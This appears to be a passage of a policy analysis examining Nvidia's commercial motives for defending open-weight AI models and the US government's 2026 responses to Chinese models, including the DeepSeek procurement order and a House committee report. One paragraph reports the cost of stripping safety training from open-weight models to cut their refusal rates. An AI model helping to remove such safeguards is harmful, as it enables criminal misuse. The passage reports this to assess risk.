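Nvidia's own open models, Nemotron, can serve as a cheap complement to its chips. Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* reports that they have been downloaded more than 45 million times from Hugging Face. It also describes the Nemotron Coalition, a group of developers that Nvidia organised to build open models with shared data, expertise and computing power. Nvidia and Mistral, another original signatory of the letter, are developing the coalition's first model, and Nvidia will base its next Nemotron models on it.

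As of July, Nvidia had committed to spend $29 billion on cloud services over several years to support research on Nemotron, its other open models and its self-driving software.

Yet Nemotron can't be the main reason Nvidia defends open weights. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored far below the leading Chinese models in Amazon's tests, so a ban on Chinese models would have removed its strongest competitors. Huang opposed such a ban, apparently willing to let Nvidia's models face tougher competition if more people ran AI on its chips.

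Six weeks after the letter, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about ten days of Nvidia's revenue at its October rate. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) described the deal as a bet that open-source AI would drive growth despite rising competition from Nvidia's major customers. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Restrictions on publishing models would reduce the value of the purchase.

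Huang promised that users would not need Nvidia's chips and that the site would continue to support rival hardware. Nvidia could keep that promise and still benefit, for example by making its own chips the easiest to set up. Huang also cited the letter as a reason for the deal and wrote that he had "coauthored" it. In July he had introduced it only as a letter that Nvidia "signed", so he may have played a larger part in writing it than he first suggested.

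### China

Nvidia has two distinct interests in China: selling chips there, and having the rest of the world run Chinese models on its hardware.

In August 2025, Huang suggested that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products there (Fortune, 2025). That is nearly a quarter of Nvidia's worldwide revenue of $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026. American export rules kept Nvidia out of most of that market. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders of the H20, a weaker chip it made for China, and it later sold only about $60 million worth under new licences. The government licensed small shipments of the more powerful H200 in February 2026, but Nvidia's November forecast still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

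The letter doesn't call for looser export rules, and successfully defending open weights would not restore those sales. But Nvidia would find it harder to argue for selling chips to Chinese developers if Washington treated their models as a threat.

Nvidia's second interest, which is more closely related to the letter, is in keeping Chinese open models available to the American companies that run them on Nvidia chips. If a ban left these companies with only more expensive models, and they used those less, they would need fewer chips. In May 2025, 14 months before the letter, Nvidia warned investors for the first time that restrictions on such models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, could hurt its business, according to the Taipei Times (2025). OECD's *Nvidia Expands Support for Chinese AI Models Amid U.S. Regulatory Risks* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Nvidia has since done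 more to optimise its products for both model families.

A ban might also weaken the link between Chinese models and American hardware. If Chinese developers could no longer reach American customers, they would have less reason to make their models run well on Nvidia's chips. A company in Jakarta using the latest Qwen model might then get the best performance from Chinese chips. Nvidia therefore had a business reason to want Chinese models in wide use, and Huang defended them by name, although the letter did not.

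### Investments in closed-model developers

Nvidia has also invested on the other side of the dispute. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. By July 2026 it held about $96 billion of shares and similar investments in other companies, more than twice as much as in January, though not all of them develop AI models. It had committed another $25 billion to AI model makers, companies that finance data centres, and other private firms.

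Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI is potentially larger. It has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease payments for a planned OpenAI data-centre site, according to Jon Peddie Research. The guarantees take effect in stages, with the first expected in fiscal 2029, and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. The maximum equals almost five months of Nvidia's profit at the October rate. In return, Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at the site to bring in $150–200 billion.

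If open models took so many of OpenAI's customers that it could not pay its bills, Nvidia could lose those sales and have to cover part of the rent. Nvidia would do best if open models attracted new users and closed developers kept growing. Huang predicts this outcome. He told Axios that open models give more people their first experience of AI, and that many of them will then pay for closed services that are more convenient and reliable. He thus treats open and closed models as complements too, whereas OpenAI's investors may reasonably worry that they are substitutes.

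These investments make it less likely that Nvidia wants open models to replace closed ones. But they give it little reason to support restrictions on open models, because growth in both kinds increases its chip sales.

Nvidia's interests did not change when Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and the company appointed Kress as his interim successor.

### Rival chips and the limits of self-interest

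Companies that host open models can choose rival chips, so open weights might reduce Nvidia's market share. AMD, a rival chipmaker, also signed the letter.

Nvidia can lose some market share without selling fewer chips if the market grows enough. If open weights reduced its share of chip sales from 80% to 60%, the market would have to grow by a third for Nvidia to sell as many chips as before. In the margin-cut example above, chip demand tripled. Nvidia may also expect to lose very little share, because many developers write software for its chips first.

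AMD's signature fits the complements argument, which applies to every chipmaker. It is harder to explain if open weights mainly strengthen Nvidia's dominance, since AMD would then have had a good reason not to sign. But commercial interest doesn't predict every signature. Cerebras, another chipmaker, did not sign, and Google signed although it sells closed models and designs its own chips.

The letter's request for publicly funded computing power would benefit Nvidia directly, since much of the money would presumably be spent on its chips. But even the $260 million a year estimated earlier for 10,000 accelerators is less than 0.1% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October rate, so fear of restrictions is a much more plausible commercial motive than hope of a subsidy.

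### Judging the arguments of interested companies

Nvidia would probably have signed the letter whether or not open weights make AI safer, so its signature is poor evidence that they do, though it isn't evidence against the claim. Researchers used open weights to discover that unlearning often fails, and Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make that finding any less sound.

A company's commercial interests help predict which mistakes it will make. Nvidia earns money from each additional use of AI, but it doesn't pay for the damage when a criminal uses a model without safeguards to break into a hospital. Even a sincere executive in that position may give too much weight to the benefits and too little to the harm. This is a good reason to look closely at the letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

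The discount should also depend on how easily others can check a claim. Anyone can look up K3's price, so it doesn't matter that Nvidia benefits when people hear that K3 is cheap. Huang's interest matters a great deal when he says there is "zero possibility" of China driving American AI companies out of business, because that forecast rests mainly on his own judgment.

Cheap open models threaten the profits of companies that sell closed ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger of open weights, just as Nvidia has a reason to play it down. But Axios points out that restrictions could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might hurt the leading labs too.

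Amodei's main objection to open weights, that a developer cannot recall them, is easy to accept because even the letter's signatories concede it. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 is also fairly credible, since independent testers reached a similar view. But Anthropic's count of exchanges in the Alibaba campaign warrants about as much caution as Huang's "zero" until someone independent examines the company's logs.

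## What the US government did after the letter

In the four months after the letter, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove one Chinese developer's products and accused several Chinese companies of copying American models. It left private businesses free to use Chinese open-weight models. By late November, officials were considering a milder measure requiring companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use.

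Most of the options that officials had discussed by July went nowhere:

| Option | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List designation of more Chinese AI developers | Not adopted |
| Sanctions on Chinese AI developers | Threatened, not adopted |
| Supply-chain rule against hosting Chinese models | Not adopted |
| Executive order on hosts' guarantees and liability | Not adopted |
| Procurement ban | Adopted for DeepSeek in civilian agencies |
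| Official warning | Partly adopted, in a September advisory about distillation |
| Public pressure on American users | Under way in Congress; disclosure rule under discussion |

Reuters reported on 18 November, in an article that The Jerusalem Post published as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That is right about sanctions and the Entity List, but the government had announced a month earlier that it was excluding DeepSeek from much of its own purchasing.

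### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the order under a 2018 law on federal supply chains, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove the products they already have, though they can ask for exceptions. The order also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology. A software company that built a chatbot on DeepSeek V4 Pro could no longer sell it to a civilian agency unless the agency got an exception.

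The order does not apply to national security systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

The order names only DeepSeek, so the software company could rebuild its chatbot on Kimi or Qwen without breaching the order. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He said his No Adversarial AI Act, which Congress had not passed, would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries.

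The DeepSeek order is dated 24 July, the same day as the letter, but DHS filed the public notice 87 days later, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). Officials must have settled the order's scope before they could consider the letter.

### The voluntary review and the September bill

The White House also has a voluntary framework, dated 31 July, for reviewing frontier models before release. It reportedly exempts American open-weight models, which would be the clearest concession to the signatories' position. But the public cannot check the wording. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a lawsuit brought by the Protect Democracy Project, the government argued it could withhold all 60 pages of records it had found, including the seven-page framework.

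An exemption from a voluntary review saves developers little, since they could already decline to take part. It is also an odd choice if the review is meant to catch dangerous models in time, because developers cannot reverse an open-weight release.

The House bill that advanced in September would encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star. Encouraging American models is close to what the signatories wanted. Publicising the risks of Chinese models would not ban anything, but it would give cautious companies another reason to avoid Kimi or Qwen.

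### The plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the disclosure plan. It would require companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. The plan was attractive because it might discourage companies from relying on Chinese AI without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

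Airbnb replied that its AI activity runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that the few Chinese models it uses are all open-source and run through approved American providers. A disclosure rule might not include that context. A company that runs one Qwen model on American servers could give customers much the same notice as a company that sends their data to a service in China.

The plan could still change behaviour, because few Americans trust Chinese models and companies could no longer keep quiet about using them.

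Officials would also have to decide what counts as use. DoorDash's count of 25 Chinese model families left out any that cost it less than $5,000. A bank whose programmers use Anysphere's Composer 2 relies on a model built from Kimi K2.5, but it could not have known this until an outside developer identified the base model. A rule covering only models that a company runs itself would miss this case, while a broader rule would require information that many companies do not have.

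The plan is compatible with the letter because it would not stop anyone from publishing or using a model. But it would embarrass some signatories, including DoorDash.

### How the House committees investigated

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. They had begun the investigation on 29 April, nearly three months before the letter, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

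Besides questioning Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, the committees received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. The 50-page report has a classified annex.

This method works well for learning why a company chose a Chinese model and how hard the model would be to replace. It is less reliable for judging the wider danger. Readers cannot tell how much the chairmen relied on classified material or on advice from frontier developers, some of which sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

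The House Homeland Security Committee gives five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose these models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply training data.
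4. China deliberately distributes open weights to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The committees support the third finding partly with a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms, which employ people to write or grade training examples, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese AI developers. The committees present the figure as reported rather than confirmed. If it is right, some American companies are openly selling Chinese developers a substitute for the answers those developers are accused of taking from Claude.

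For the fifth finding, the committees cite an estimate that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. That is at least 22 times what researchers spent undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, but many criminal groups could afford it.

The committees also examined Chinese military purchasing. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project asked for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, IANS reports. Large American companies use some of the same model families. Military use does not make the companies' copies dangerous, since an army and a bank can run the same operating system. The two requests suggest that China's military values open weights, as a Korean bank might, because they work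 without a connection to an outside provider.

### The recommendations, and how they compare with the letter

The report makes 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. Smalley, Bot Mutiny and IANS describe the main proposals. On the day of publication, the chairmen also asked President Trump to help American developers of open-weight models get federal computing access and government customers, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

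| The signatories' request | The chairmen's nearest proposal |
|---|---|
| Computing power for start-ups and researchers | An American open-weight initiative, with access to federal computing for developers |
| "Strong application layers" | Federal agencies should use these developers' products |
| Shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models; scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled data to Chinese AI developers |
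| Targeted measures against unlawful extraction | Costs for those who extract capabilities illicitly |
| No "premature restrictions on open models" | No Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work or high-risk functions of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use |
| – | A standard for recording where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials |

The chairmen's proposals for American models go at least as far as those in the letter. Government purchasing could be especially valuable to a company like Reflection, because an open-weight developer cannot charge for downloads but can charge agencies for support and customised versions.

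Their restrictions apply only to Chinese models, which the letter never mentions. The ban on Chinese models in contract work would cover private companies that serve the government, and the infrastructure ban could cover companies that don't, such as a water utility. Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer support under both bans. A signatory that cared mainly about American open models could support everything in the right-hand column.

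An AI bill of materials lists the models inside a product. It would work together with the standard for recording origins. With both in place, Anysphere would have recorded Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base model when it built Composer 2. A company that put Composer 2 into its own software would pass that record on, and a government buyer could then see the connection to Moonshot without investigating.

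The system depends on honest records at every step. Someone who renames a Chinese model can leave out its origin, and later users may unknowingly repeat the omission. Outsiders can sometimes discover the origin, as one did with Composer 2, but a buyer cannot rely on that.

The standard would also need a rule about models that are only partly Chinese. Reuters lists Thinking Machines' Inkling among the American open-weight models, but the company used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's early training data. Classifying Inkling as Chinese would exclude one of the American alternatives the chairmen want to promote, while classifying it as American would let a developer train a new model heavily on Kimi's answers and call it American.

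The report is not binding. Agencies could adopt some of its recommendations themselves, but a lasting ban would probably need a law. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse. The September bill, the No Adversarial AI Act and the distillation bill, H.R. 8283, would then all have to be reintroduced.

### Smuggled chips and the pressure on Nvidia

Nvidia cannot sell its most powerful chips to China without a licence, so smugglers buy them elsewhere and ship them on. At a hearing in April, Moolenaar called smuggling a "pervasive threat" and cited a $2.5 billion case the Justice Department had announced in March. He said it would be the largest export control violation in US history, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. If accelerators cost $40,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 of them, almost 1,000 times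 as many as Moonshot recommends for running K3.

In November, attention returned to unpunished cases of Nvidia chip smuggling. Reuters connects this with allegations about Huang's private life. The renewed attention increased pressure on the administration, which is responsible for enforcing the export rules, to act against Chinese technology more generally. Smuggling does not in itself show that Nvidia did anything wrong, since a reseller can pass chips on without telling Nvidia.

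The cases are relevant to open weights because Chinese developers can use smuggled chips to train models that they then give away. The letter does not rule out the stricter enforcement that Amodei favours, which would still let American businesses use existing Chinese models.

### Whether the letter made a difference

By late November, the government had not restricted private use of open-weight models, which was the outcome the signatories wanted. This is only weak evidence that the letter had influence, because officials had already dropped four proposals in 2025 without any letter. For example, someone might start with a 50% estimate that the letter mattered, and expect no ban with a probability of 95% if it did and 85% if it did not. The absence of a ban should then raise their estimate only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever a ban was unlikely even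 without the letter.

Relations with Beijing are probably the main reason the US imposed no sanctions and made no Entity List designations. In May, *Priorities for Sustaining Stability in U.S.-China Relations* (Hsiao 2026) described a "tactical truce" that was likely to keep relations fairly stable for the rest of the year. Both governments had learned in 2025 how much economic pain the other could cause. The Commerce Department's pause in Entity List additions began long before the letter and covered companies of every kind, not just AI companies. Trump struck a warm tone when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The truce did not prevent the September advisory or the publication of the DeepSeek order, but both did less damage to Chinese companies than sanctions would have.

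A general preference for light regulation explains less. It fits the disclosure plan and Axios's account of why officials stopped the 2025 proposals, but the June order against Anthropic's models shows the administration was willing to interfere with frontier models when it saw a security reason.

Enforcement problems may have deterred officials from banning the use of Chinese models. Purchasing and disclosure rules are easier to enforce because they apply to agencies and companies that the government can identify. But sanctions on Moonshot would also have been fairly easy to enforce against large American hosts, so enforcement problems do not explain why the government didn't impose them.

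David Sacks's influence is hard to separate from the letter's, because he had publicly called for something like it. If he persuaded officials to hold back, the letter may have helped by showing how many companies agreed with him.

The letter more plausibly influenced the review framework, which is dated a week later and reportedly exempts American open models. Reuters's sources also said that officials were wary of angering industry, and officials could see from the letter how much of it they might anger. The letter may also have influenced the House investigation's questions. On 31 July, the House Committee on Homeland Security said the investigation was examining whether "cyber defenders" had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. That resembles the signatories' argument, though the committee could have got the idea elsewhere.

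Drafts of the framework from before 24 July would be the most useful evidence, because if they already contained the exemption, the letter did not cause it. Records of Sacks's advice could also show whether officials had decided before the letter.

The next change in relations with Beijing will be another test of why Commerce has not listed Moonshot and DeepSeek. If the truce breaks down and Commerce lists them along with Chinese chipmakers, the truce had probably protected them. If it lists the chipmakers but not the AI developers, pressure from American companies or from Sacks becomes a more likely explanation.
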